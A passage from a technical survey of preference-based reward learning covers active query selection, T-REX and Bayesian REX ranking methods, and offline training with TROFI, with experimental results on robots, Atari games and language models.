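Each reward model in the ensemble learned from its own random resample of the stored answers. Pairs the person had declined to compare were not stored. The models therefore tended to agree where there were many relevant answers and to differ where there were few. To choose questions, the system drew many clip pairs from the policy's most recent behaviour, had every model predict the preferred clip, and sent the person the pairs whose predictions varied most across the models. The policy trained on the average of the models' rewards.

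Christiano and colleagues, who introduced the deep-learning version of the method, also ran this system with pairs drawn uniformly at random. The results suggested that choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and thought that a learner should ideally consider the expected value of the information in each answer.

### Designing new scenes to ask about

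All these rules pick from the available pairs of trajectories. If there is no rug in the room, no pair can show whether the teacher minds the robot crossing one. *CRED* (Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design; Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner change the scene as well as the trajectories. It works with rewards that are weighted sums of features.

Within a given scene, the learner draws many sets of weights from its posterior and keeps a few that differ strongly from each other. For each set it keeps, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct. It then computes the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest gain. An outer search repeats this in different simulated scenes, using Bayesian optimisation to choose the next scene from a statistical model fitted to the gains found so far. The teacher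 then sees the pair with the highest gain across all the scenes tried.

The researchers simulated ten users in each of three tasks. The scene settings were the wind in a moon-landing game, the positions of objects on a table over which a robot arm carries coffee, and the surfaces of the streets on a delivery route. They measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a wide range of feature values. CRED reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 in the three tasks. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in the landing game and within 10 in the coffee task. A baseline that planned for the average of the posterior and added random exploration levelled off at about 0.6.

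That baseline stayed in a single scene, so it could not learn about features that never appeared there, even though the measure covered them. This is a fair test for a delivery robot that will travel through many streets, but it shows little about whether choosing trajectories carefully helps in a fixed setting. Comparing CRED with variants that draw scenes at random is more informative. CRED did better than all of these variants, except that one was competitive in the delivery task. That variant chose the most informative pair from random trajectories, which were more varied because they did not have to reach the goal.

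In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task for each of three methods. In the table task, the median correlation with the true reward was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random scenes, and 0.51 for the single-scene baseline. In the delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All differences were statistically significant except the one between CRED and random scenes in the table task. Participants also rated CRED's questions as easier.

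The researchers told participants what to prefer, which was to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This gave the study a true reward to measure against, but it tested whether people could express an assigned preference in six answers, not whether the method could discover their own. Tung and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, since the outer search has to run a separate search over trajectories for every scene it considers.

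### What choosing can save in theory

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask how many labels a learner needs to predict the preferred item correctly in every pair of a fixed pool, with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights θ. Let z be the difference between the features of the two items in a pair. The product z·θ is then the difference in reward, or margin, and the learner has to get its sign right. The difficulty of a pool is

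ρ\* = min over λ of the largest value, over all pairs z, of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (z·θ)²

Here λ is the share of the labels that goes to each pair, and H(λ) measures how much information those labels carry about the weights. The numerator is the learner's uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator is the squared margin. If the learner is equally uncertain about two pairs, the one with half the margin needs four times as many labels.

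Since the learner doesn't know θ, the algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose preferred item is already clear, and allocates the next labels to settle the rest. The number of labels grows with ρ\*, apart from logarithmic factors and further terms that include the labels used in a warm-up stage. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that meets the same target. The ρ\* term is within a constant factor of that bound, and that factor depends on how lopsided the true preferences are. It is about 1.4 if all preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and about 13 if they range from 1% to 99%.

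They also give a simpler, greedy rule. For each pair, the learner estimates the margin and the half-width of its confidence interval, then asks about the pair whose half-width exceeds the size of the estimated margin by the most. If a margin is 3 ± 2, its size is quite uncertain, but the whole interval is above zero, so the preferred item is clear. If it is 0.2 ± 0.5, the interval is narrower but includes zero, so the learner should ask about that pair first.

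Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small margin ε and the rest with a margin of 1. A rule that always asks about the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² of them, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and ε at 0.1, that is 2,000 labels against 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random questions are also spread evenly, so they should do about as badly as the widest-interval rule.

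How many labels choosing questions saves depends on what the learner needs to get right. In the example, about 100 of the 120 labels go to a single pair of almost equally good items. The proof treats each label as an independent draw with the same probability, but a person asked the same question again may simply repeat their answer. Confusing two nearly equal items also does little harm to a policy, so a learner that only needs good behaviour has less reason to work out which is better. Information gain gives a pair a low score once the learner knows that it is close, because the answer would be nearly a coin toss. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

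They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. A frozen language model turned the text into features, the learner requested labels in batches of 50, and the results were averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Rewards learned with the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those learned with random questions or four other rules. They then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two other reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule again did better on average, although some confidence intervals included zero.

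In a test on artificial data, a plausible rule for choosing questions came last, behind choosing at random. The pool had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. Apart from the direction of the true weights, the hard pairs all shared one direction in feature space. The rule always picked the pair with the smallest estimated margin, so it chose the hard pairs, whose labels gave little information about the other directions.

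### Tests on simulated robots

Bıyık and colleagues compared questions chosen by information gain with random questions in three simulations: a driving task, a robot that knocks a falling capsule into a basket, and a swimming robot. They modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which can represent curved relationships between features and reward. The learner could ask up to 200 questions, and choosing them by information gain clearly sped up learning.

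The measured advantage of choosing questions depended on the test set. The pool came from random actions, so most trajectories were dull, with the car edging back and forth or the robot missing the capsule. Bıyık and colleagues therefore built a test set of clearly different trajectories. They warn that if the test set is too large, dull trajectories fill it, and random questions then seem to do as well as chosen ones or even better. Choosing helped the learner understand rare behaviour, and a test of mostly common behaviour can hide that benefit.

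*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends information gain to neural-network rewards. Its method, PreferenceEKF, relies on the observation that a large network can often learn a task by varying far fewer numbers than it has parameters. The method first trains the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, records how the parameters move, and picks out the 200 main directions of change. It then keeps a Gaussian posterior over positions along those directions and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter approximates the curved Bradley–Terry model with a straight line near the current estimate. An answer changes the estimate most when the predicted probability was near 50%.

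The learner can draw any number of reward models from this posterior, and the filter only has to process the newest answer. A PreferenceEKF run with chosen questions took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace approximation and 780 for Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling of the network's last layer. PreferenceEKF was also about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that the comparison favours PreferenceEKF, because the other methods retrain on all the answers each time. But when they cut the other methods' computation to match, those that depend on gradient descent failed to learn.

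The main experiment covered 12 simulated control tasks, with 12 runs of each. The learner chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short segments. A program answered them using the true reward, and roughly 5–15% of its answers were wrong. The researchers scored each method by how well it predicted 3,000 held-out comparisons throughout learning. The table shows the difference in score between choosing questions by information gain and choosing them at random.

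| How the learner represents its uncertainty | Gain from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions clearly helped the ensemble and did nothing for dropout. For PreferenceEKF, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. With chosen questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Only 0.01 of its score came from choosing, so with random questions it would still score about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. In this experiment, a better way of learning from the answers raised the score more than a better choice of questions. The rule for choosing questions also mattered, since neither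 disagreement nor plain uncertainty gave PreferenceEKF or the Monte Carlo method an advantage over random questions.

Zhou and Biyik also tested the five methods on labels that crowd workers had given in an earlier project. None predicted these labels well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that this is because the workers had different preferences, whereas the methods assume a single teacher. This is plausible, but they did not check it by separating the workers. Individual workers' answers may also have been too noisy or may not have followed the Bradley–Terry model. Zhao and Jun did find that choosing questions helped on human labels, so it may still be useful with people.

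Better predictions also did not lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods, and either matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. To check for the problem that Shin and colleagues identified, the researchers included a zero-reward policy, which did worse on most tasks than a policy trained on the true reward. The rewards therefore mattered, but the differences between the learned rewards were too small to affect the final policies.

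### Tests on language models

Language models are a harder test of question selection, because a trained model already produces sensible candidates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is how much more likely it has become since the start of training. In the online version, the current model writes the candidate responses and a judge labels selected pairs.

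The selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy. It then picks the candidate pairs for these prompts that have the largest difference in implicit reward. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. They gave both methods the same number of labels and ran each combination of model, task and judge with three random seeds. Other AI models supplied all the labels. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

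Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. The largest of these six gaps was on the harmlessness task, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model won 85% of comparisons after random selection and 66% after active selection. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

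Active selection prevented some collapses. In the harmlessness task, random selection lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4. Results varied widely between seeds, with some runs failing completely while others were fine. In one run that collapsed, the average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. But active selection did not reliably prevent losses. On the instruction-following task, it lowered scores by an average of over 9 points in three combinations, and in one of these random selection raised them by 1 point.

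Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on two datasets, with models no larger than 7 billion parameters. They say stronger models might leave even less room for selection, or might behave differently. The second stage of their rule also differs from information gain. A large difference in implicit reward means the model already confidently predicts which response is better, so the answer teaches it much only when that prediction is wrong.

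Results on reasoning problems are more favourable to selection. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules with random choice over four rounds of 300 labels each. GPT-5 supplied the labels, with the correct solutions for reference. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved after the last round. The combined rule uses both the entropy of the responses and the model's uncertainty about which one is better.

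| Model and problem set | Before training | Random questions | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B, physics (WebInstruct) | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

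The combined rule beat random choice in five of the six cases, by between 1 and 8 points. The table gives one score per method and no measure of spread, so the gains of about 1 point may be noise. The result may differ from that of *Random Is Hard to Beat* because this rule favours pairs the model is unsure about, instead of those with the largest reward difference. It could also differ because reasoning problems have correct answers, so a label can correct a definite mistake.

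Xu and colleagues report larger gains for their own method, CoAct, but it also trains on labels the model gives itself and on new problems it writes, so the gains do not come from choosing questions alone. On school mathematics with Llama3-8B, the full method scored 43.6%, 9 points above asking at random. Without the extra data, its selection rule scored 36.4%, less than 2 points above random.

### When choosing should pay

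How many answers a selection rule can save depends first on how many of the available questions are useful. Suppose one question in ten gives 0.53 bits of information and the others give none. A perfect rule would initially get as much information from one answer as random choice gets from ten. If nine questions in ten give 0.53 bits, the perfect rule saves only about a tenth of the answers. The robot simulations resemble the first case, because random actions rarely produce interesting behaviour. Oh and colleagues suspect that online training of language models resembles the second, because responses from the current model are already relevant and varied. CRED can also create useful questions when the pool has none.

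The learner also needs a good estimate of what it doesn't know and a teacher whose answers fit its model. Dropout gave no benefit even with a simulated teacher that followed the Bradley–Terry model. When a crowd has mixed preferences, a question can look informative simply because the workers disagree, and more answers will not settle it for a learner that assumes a single reward.

Finally, the labels that the learner saves must be worth more than the computation. In the language-model experiments by Oh and colleagues, selection added almost three minutes of processor time per cycle and did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed from an inexpensive AI judge. If a person had to walk in an exoskeleton to answer each question, avoiding a useless comparison would be worth three minutes of computation.

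## How do ranked demonstrations yield a reward?

In Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), the teacher ranks all the demonstrations before learning starts, so the algorithm doesn't choose any questions to ask. T-REX cuts the ranked trajectories into thousands of training examples, fits a reward network to them, and trains a policy on that reward. Brown and colleagues designed it for demonstrators who know what they want but perform badly.

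### From a ranking to a reward network

The teacher can order the demonstrations by comparing pairs or by rating each one on a scale. (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, fit a reward directly to ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and match or beat earlier rating-based and preference-based methods on simulated robots.) T-REX needs only the states in each trajectory, not the actions, so a video of the screen is enough to learn from a game. It then works as follows:

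1. Pick two demonstrations of different rank at random.
2. Cut a segment of the same length from each.
3. Label the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one, whatever it shows.
4. Have the network predict a reward for every state in both segments, and add these up to get two predicted returns.
5. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss from the two returns and adjust the network to reduce it.
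6. After many such pairs, fix the network and train a policy by reinforcement learning, with the network's output as the reward.

Each Atari game had 12 demonstrations, from which the researchers usually cut 6,000 pairs of segments. Each segment was 50 to 100 observations long, and each observation was a stack of four video frames. The researchers masked the score and the number of lives because the network could otherwise have learned to read the score off the screen.

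Cutting segments produces many examples but makes the labels less accurate. In the docking task, one run reached the dock after six of its ten steps and another after nine. There are 64 ways to pair a three-step segment from one run with a three-step segment from the other. In 31 pairs, the label is right because the segment from the faster run spends more time on the dock. In 29 the two segments tie. In the other 4 the label is wrong, because the segment from the slower run includes that run's one step on the dock, while the segment from the faster run ends before the robot gets there. The network has to find a reward that fits the labels on average.

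### The rule about start times

For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues also required the segment from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. In the docking example, this leaves 36 possible pairs, of which 26 are labelled correctly, 10 are ties and none are wrong. The researchers found that the rule improved performance. They suggest it helps by removing comparisons between a late part of a bad game and an early part of a good one, and by encouraging rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

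The second effect is also a bias, because the better segment now starts later in almost every pair. A network could predict the labels by estimating how much time has passed, without learning anything about skill. This does little harm in Breakout, where the player destroys a wall of bricks with a ball, since a later screen usually shows fewer bricks. But if the docking robot's camera could see a clock, the network could reward a later time on the clock instead of docking. The rule builds in the designers' belief that later states are usually better, which is reasonable for many games but not for a task in which the robot should hold a steady state.

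As in the docking task, equal-length segments also leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. The zero point matters during policy training because Atari games vary in length. If every step has a positive reward, surviving longer increases the total. To avoid problems of scale, Brown and colleagues passed the predicted rewards through a sigmoid function, which squeezes them between 0 and 1. This also makes the reward at every step positive.

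Policies trained using short segments scored no points in Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking other cars, so the researchers used 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories instead. They kept only every third to sixth frame.

### Why the reward can point beyond the best demonstration

T-REX learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, ranked from worst to best. A reward equal to the robot's speed explains this ranking, and a robot running at 10 metres per second would earn a higher reward than any demonstrator.

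A ranking also shows how bad the alternatives are. In their paper on D-REX, the version with automatic rankings, Brown and colleagues describe a choice between three actions in which the expert always takes the first. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the others fully explains this behaviour, even if the second action is far worse than the third. If the environment changes and the first action no longer works, the learner cannot use that reward to choose between the other two. Ranking one trajectory for each action solves the problem. Brown and colleagues also prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing only the best policy does, although a ranking of 12 demonstrations is far from complete.

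Nothing guarantees that the learned trend continues beyond the demonstrations, though. A reward could equal speed up to 3 metres per second and then fall by 1 for each further metre per second. It would give every demonstrated state the same reward as the simpler rule, and so have the same loss, but running faster than the best demonstrator would lower the reward. Whether the network ends up closer to this reward or the simpler one depends on its design and training, not on the ranking.

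The network can also learn only about features that vary with rank. If the docking robot spends two steps on the rug in every demonstration, the rug's reward cancels out of every comparison, and the ranking provides no evidence about whether the teacher minds the robot driving on it. If a feature rises with rank by coincidence, the network assigns it too much reward.

Brown and colleagues checked how far the trend held by comparing predicted with true returns on trajectories much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in five of the eight Atari games and less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Space Invaders, the predicted reward was highest for a screen on which the player had destroyed all the aliens, which no demonstration had achieved.

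### Results on Atari games

The demonstrations came from a partly trained reinforcement-learning agent, saved at different stages of training, and a program ranked them by their true scores. Ranking by true score is the most favourable case for T-REX, because people rank less accurately. The researchers then trained the policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

The researchers compared T-REX with two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) infers which actions the demonstrator took and copies them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the policy to make the two harder to distinguish. BCO received the same 12 demonstrations as T-REX. GAIL received 10 demonstrations comparable to the best of those 12, along with the actions. The last column of the table,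 taken from the D-REX experiments, shows the score of a policy trained without demonstrations, on a reward of 1 for every time step.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | not tested |
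| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 | 624 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than twice as high in four. It also beat both imitation methods in seven games, but one of them, GAIL, is a weak baseline on Atari, where earlier work had already found that methods of its type fail.

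The last column shows that the demonstrations were easy to beat. An agent rewarded only for survival outscored the best demonstration in five of the seven games tested, and in Beam Rider it also beat T-REX. The comparison draws on two papers, but both used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for the same number of frames. The best evidence that the network learned something about the task from the ranking comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can keep the game going indefinitely by doing nothing. Rewarding survival earned almost no points in these games, whereas T-REX scored 587 in Enduro and 747 in Seaquest. T-REX's large lead in Breakout also suggests that it learned more than a reward for staying alive.

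The researchers trained three policies per game, each from a different random seed, and reported the one with the best average score over 30 plays. If results across seeds are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best policy also requires the true score. The margins in Breakout and Enduro are too large for this selection to explain, but it may account for some of the 4-point gain in Pong.

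In Pong, the network overfitted to the poor demonstrations, and the policy's gain came from a tendency to play long games without a clear winner rather than from learning to win. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, a maze game in which the player must blow up walls, fight enemies and rescue people. This is probably because the learned reward extrapolated poorly and the game is more complex. In Q\*bert, the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in this game, so the policy's score is weak evidence that the network learned the task.

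Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, still ranked by true score. T-REX exceeded the best human game in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It failed in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Like Hero, both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several goals.

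### Results on simulated robots

The robot experiments, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, also used true rankings. The goal was to move forward as fast as possible. The researchers grouped the demonstrations into stages, with better ones in the later stages, and measured the distance travelled. They reported averages over 25 trials from five training runs, instead of the best run. They cut the segments at random, without the rule about start times.

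| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
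| Hopper, stage 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

In stage 1 of the HalfCheetah experiments, the robot in the demonstrations had only learned to crawl. The T-REX policy also crawled, but almost four times as far. The extrapolation captured that faster is better, but not that an upright gait would be faster still, and the policy went less than a quarter as far as one trained on the true reward. T-REX learned a nearly optimal gait only in stage 3, where the demonstrations included attempts to walk upright.

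The method can fail, as it did with the four-legged Ant. The best of the 40 demonstrations in stage 2 covered 54.6 units, but the T-REX policy covered only 7.3. The predicted returns also tracked the true ones less closely for this robot. A teacher could not have predicted this failure from the ranking alone.

The reward in these experiments was partly learned. It was the average output of five reward networks plus the simulator's standard penalty for using large forces. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the learned part was necessary, but the designers still supplied some knowledge of what good movement looks like.

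### A distribution over rewards

T-REX returns a single reward and no measure of how uncertain it is. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which estimates a posterior over rewards from the same kind of ranking. Earlier Bayesian methods had to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem for every reward sampled. On an Atari game, each sample would take more than ten hours. Bayesian REX draws 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

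It is this fast because it varies only the last layer of the network. A first stage of training teaches the network to summarise each observation as 64 features, φ(s). This stage combines the T-REX loss with tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next state or the number of steps between two states. The method then freezes these features and writes the reward as a weighted sum, w·φ(s). The return of a trajectory is

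R(τ) = w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) = Σ φ(s) over the states in τ

The sums Φ(τ) do not depend on the weights, so the method computes them once and stores them. To sample from the posterior, it starts with random weights and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that makes the weights more probable given the ranking, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable.

In small grid worlds with four features, Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX random trajectories ranked by true return, and gave standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning the same number of optimal demonstrations. With two trajectories each, Bayesian REX fell short of the best policy's return by 1.78 and the standard method by 0.04. With ten each, both fell short by about 0.02, so an accurate ranking of ten random trajectories was as useful as ten optimal demonstrations. When both methods received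 only optimal demonstrations, however, the standard method did better.

With the same 12 demonstrations as T-REX, policies trained on the average reward under the posterior beat T-REX in three of five Atari games and lost in two. They scored 391 to T-REX's 221 in Breakout, but 488 to its 587 in Enduro. (An appendix table swaps some of the columns, but a separate evaluation of the Enduro policies supports these figures.) The comparison does not show that the posterior itself helped, because Bayesian REX also had the extra feature training and did not use the sigmoid.

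The posterior is more useful for judging a policy before anyone relies on it. The method runs the policy 100 times, averages its features and multiplies the averages by each sampled set of weights to get a range of predicted returns. The fifth percentile of that range is a cautious estimate. In Beam Rider, the best of four partly trained policies had a predicted return of 57.6, while a policy that never pressed a button had 102.5. The idle policy earned about one nineteenth as much predicted reward per step, but its games lasted 34 times as long. The cautious estimate put the idle policy far below the partly trained one, at −1,557 compared with 31.5.

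In other games the cautious estimate was misleading. A Breakout policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, but its fifth percentile was −370. The idle policy scored zero and had a fifth percentile of 1.0, so a designer who relied on the cautious estimate would have picked the idle policy. The low estimate for the good policy was still reasonable, since the best demonstration had scored only 32 and no demonstrator had reached the top layers of bricks. In Seaquest, the idle policy looked good on both the average and the cautious estimate.

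Adding a few rankings fixed both cases. In Breakout, the researchers ranked one game by the good policy above the original demonstrations and one idle game below them. The good policy's fifth percentile rose to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, ranking one idle segment last was enough. Someone still has to imagine or see the bad behaviour before they can rank it. Brown and colleagues also note that the safety of the estimates depends on their assumptions, including accurate preferences and features that capture what matters. If the 64 features omit something the teacher cares about, no set of weights can represent it, and the posterior will not show the omission.

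*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds such corrections into policy training and does without a ranking. Its method, LEOS-IL, learns from several demonstrators of unknown skill. It first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. From this it estimates how skilled each demonstrator is and how likely each pair is to come from an optimal policy. It uses these estimates as the reward, and keeps updating them with the policy's own behaviour. An expert needs to answer only a few queries so that the method doesn't confuse good behaviour with bad. But the method assumes that all demonstrators mix the same optimal and the same suboptimal behaviour, and differ only in the proportions.

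### Learning the policy without an environment

T-REX can learn its reward from recordings alone, but the policy still has to practise in the environment. *TROFI* removes this requirement. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) developed it at the game company Electronic Arts, where developers have large amounts of recorded play but often no reward function. Someone ranks a subset of the recorded trajectories, and T-REX learns a reward from them. The learned reward is then used to label every state in the full dataset, including the unranked part. Finally, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, TD3+BC, trains a policy on the labelled data. TD3+BC favours actions with high predicted value but penalises the policy for straying from the recorded actions, because unfamiliar actions can't be tested using the data.

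The main experiment used 12 datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running robots, ranked by true return. The table shows scores averaged over the datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 82.7 |
| TROFI, with the best ranked share for each dataset | 84.8 |
| TROFI, all trajectories ranked | 80.0 |
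| TROFI, 50% ranked | 82.3 |
| TROFI, 10% ranked | 80.9 |
| TROFI, 5% ranked | 80.3 |
| Constant reward | 36.3 |
| No reward (behavioural cloning) | 48.6 |

In their main comparison, Sestini and colleagues used whichever share of ranked trajectories had worked best on each dataset, and TROFI scored slightly higher than training on the true reward. With the same share on every dataset, whichever share is chosen, it scores slightly lower. More usefully, ranking 5% of the trajectories, only ten in one of the hopping datasets, worked about as well as ranking all of them. A constant reward scored low, so the learned reward mattered, unlike in many of the offline benchmarks that Shin and colleagues examined.

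On some datasets, TROFI clearly beat training on the true reward, scoring 80 against 59 on one hopping dataset. Sestini and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm estimating future returns more accurately from the learned reward. When they rescaled the true reward on a running dataset to resemble the learned one, performance improved there too. So the learned reward did better because it was easier to train on, not because it described the task better.

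Two other tests are less informative about the learned reward. In a 3D city game, TROFI scored 34.5 and the true reward 34.4, but a constant reward scored 33.1 and behavioural cloning 33.8. An informative reward was only slightly better than a constant one, although a random reward scored only 17.5. On 12 datasets of a robot hand handling objects, TROFI totalled 128 points and the true reward 124, while behavioural cloning totalled 707. TD3+BC failed on most of these datasets regardless of the reward, so a better ranking would not have helped.

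Offline training on T-REX rewards is also used outside robotics and games. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses T-REX to learn a reward from noisy rankings of how software agents performed business tasks, then trains a policy offline on that reward.

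## Do these methods work without a ground-truth reward?

Most experiments so far used simulated tasks that already have a reward, such as the score of a game. Experimenters can use this ground-truth reward in four ways, each of which a developer without a true reward has to replace. They can train the policy on it, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They can have a program produce the labels by comparing true returns, instead of asking a person. They can train an agent on it and save copies along the way to get demonstrations of graded quality. Finally, they can use it to tune the method and score the result.

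Neither dueling posterior sampling nor T-REX needs the true reward to train its policy, although the T-REX robots kept the standard reward's penalty for large forces. The main experiments still used the true reward in other ways. Novoseller and colleagues used it to generate the simulated teacher's answers and to score the results. Brown and colleagues relied on it more in testing T-REX, because they used it both to train the agents that gave the demonstrations and to rank those demonstrations. They also adjusted how often they saved these agents to suit each game. In Enduro the agent scored nothing for the first 3,000 training updates, so they took demonstrations only after that. In Seaquest it improved so fast that they saved it ten times as often as usual. Twelve recordings of one person may be much closer in quality than these demonstrations, and so harder to rank.

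Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two practical reasons for this in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning: testing many algorithms on people takes too long, and nobody has access to a person's true reward to score the result. Some later studies replace the task's reward with simulated users. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of 30 simulated users a hidden scoring formula, and used these formulas both to label the data and to evaluate the policies. The table shows where each experiment uses a true reward.

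| Experiment | Trains the policy | Supplies the labels | Produces graded behaviour | Tunes or scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling posterior sampling, Novoseller and colleagues | No | Yes, with noise | No demonstrations | Yes |
| T-REX, main experiments, Brown and colleagues | Only the force penalty, on robots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T-REX, human players | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| T-REX, crowd workers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
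| T-REX, time order | Only the force penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| D-REX, Brown and colleagues | No | No | It trains the demonstrator; noise creates the grades | Yes |
| B-Pref, Lee and colleagues | No | Yes, with scripted errors | No demonstrations | Yes |
| Offline benchmarks, Shin and colleagues | No | Yes | In some datasets | Yes |
| Offline orbiting task, Shin and colleagues | No | No | No | No, judged by eye |
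| R4, human ratings, Kharyal and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated users, Kim and colleagues | No | Each user's own formula | In some datasets | Each user's own formula |

Only the orbiting task has no true reward in any column. Six people taught a simulated robot to circle an open space anticlockwise by comparing recordings of it moving between random points. All six succeeded, although no recording contained a complete circle. In a maze task that did have a true reward, training on labels from the same study scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. The exoskeleton trials with LineCoSpar also had no true reward. Such experiments should be more common. According to a review that Kharyal and colleagues cite, researchers tested fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

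### Rankings from crowd workers

Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking on Atari with labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker watched two videos of the same game, read a short description of its goal, and chose the better performance or "Not Sure". They collected six labels for each pair of demonstrations and used the most common answer. They dropped a pair if the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 possible pairs in each game. Accuracy in the table is the share of the remaining pairs on which the workers' answer agreed with the true score.

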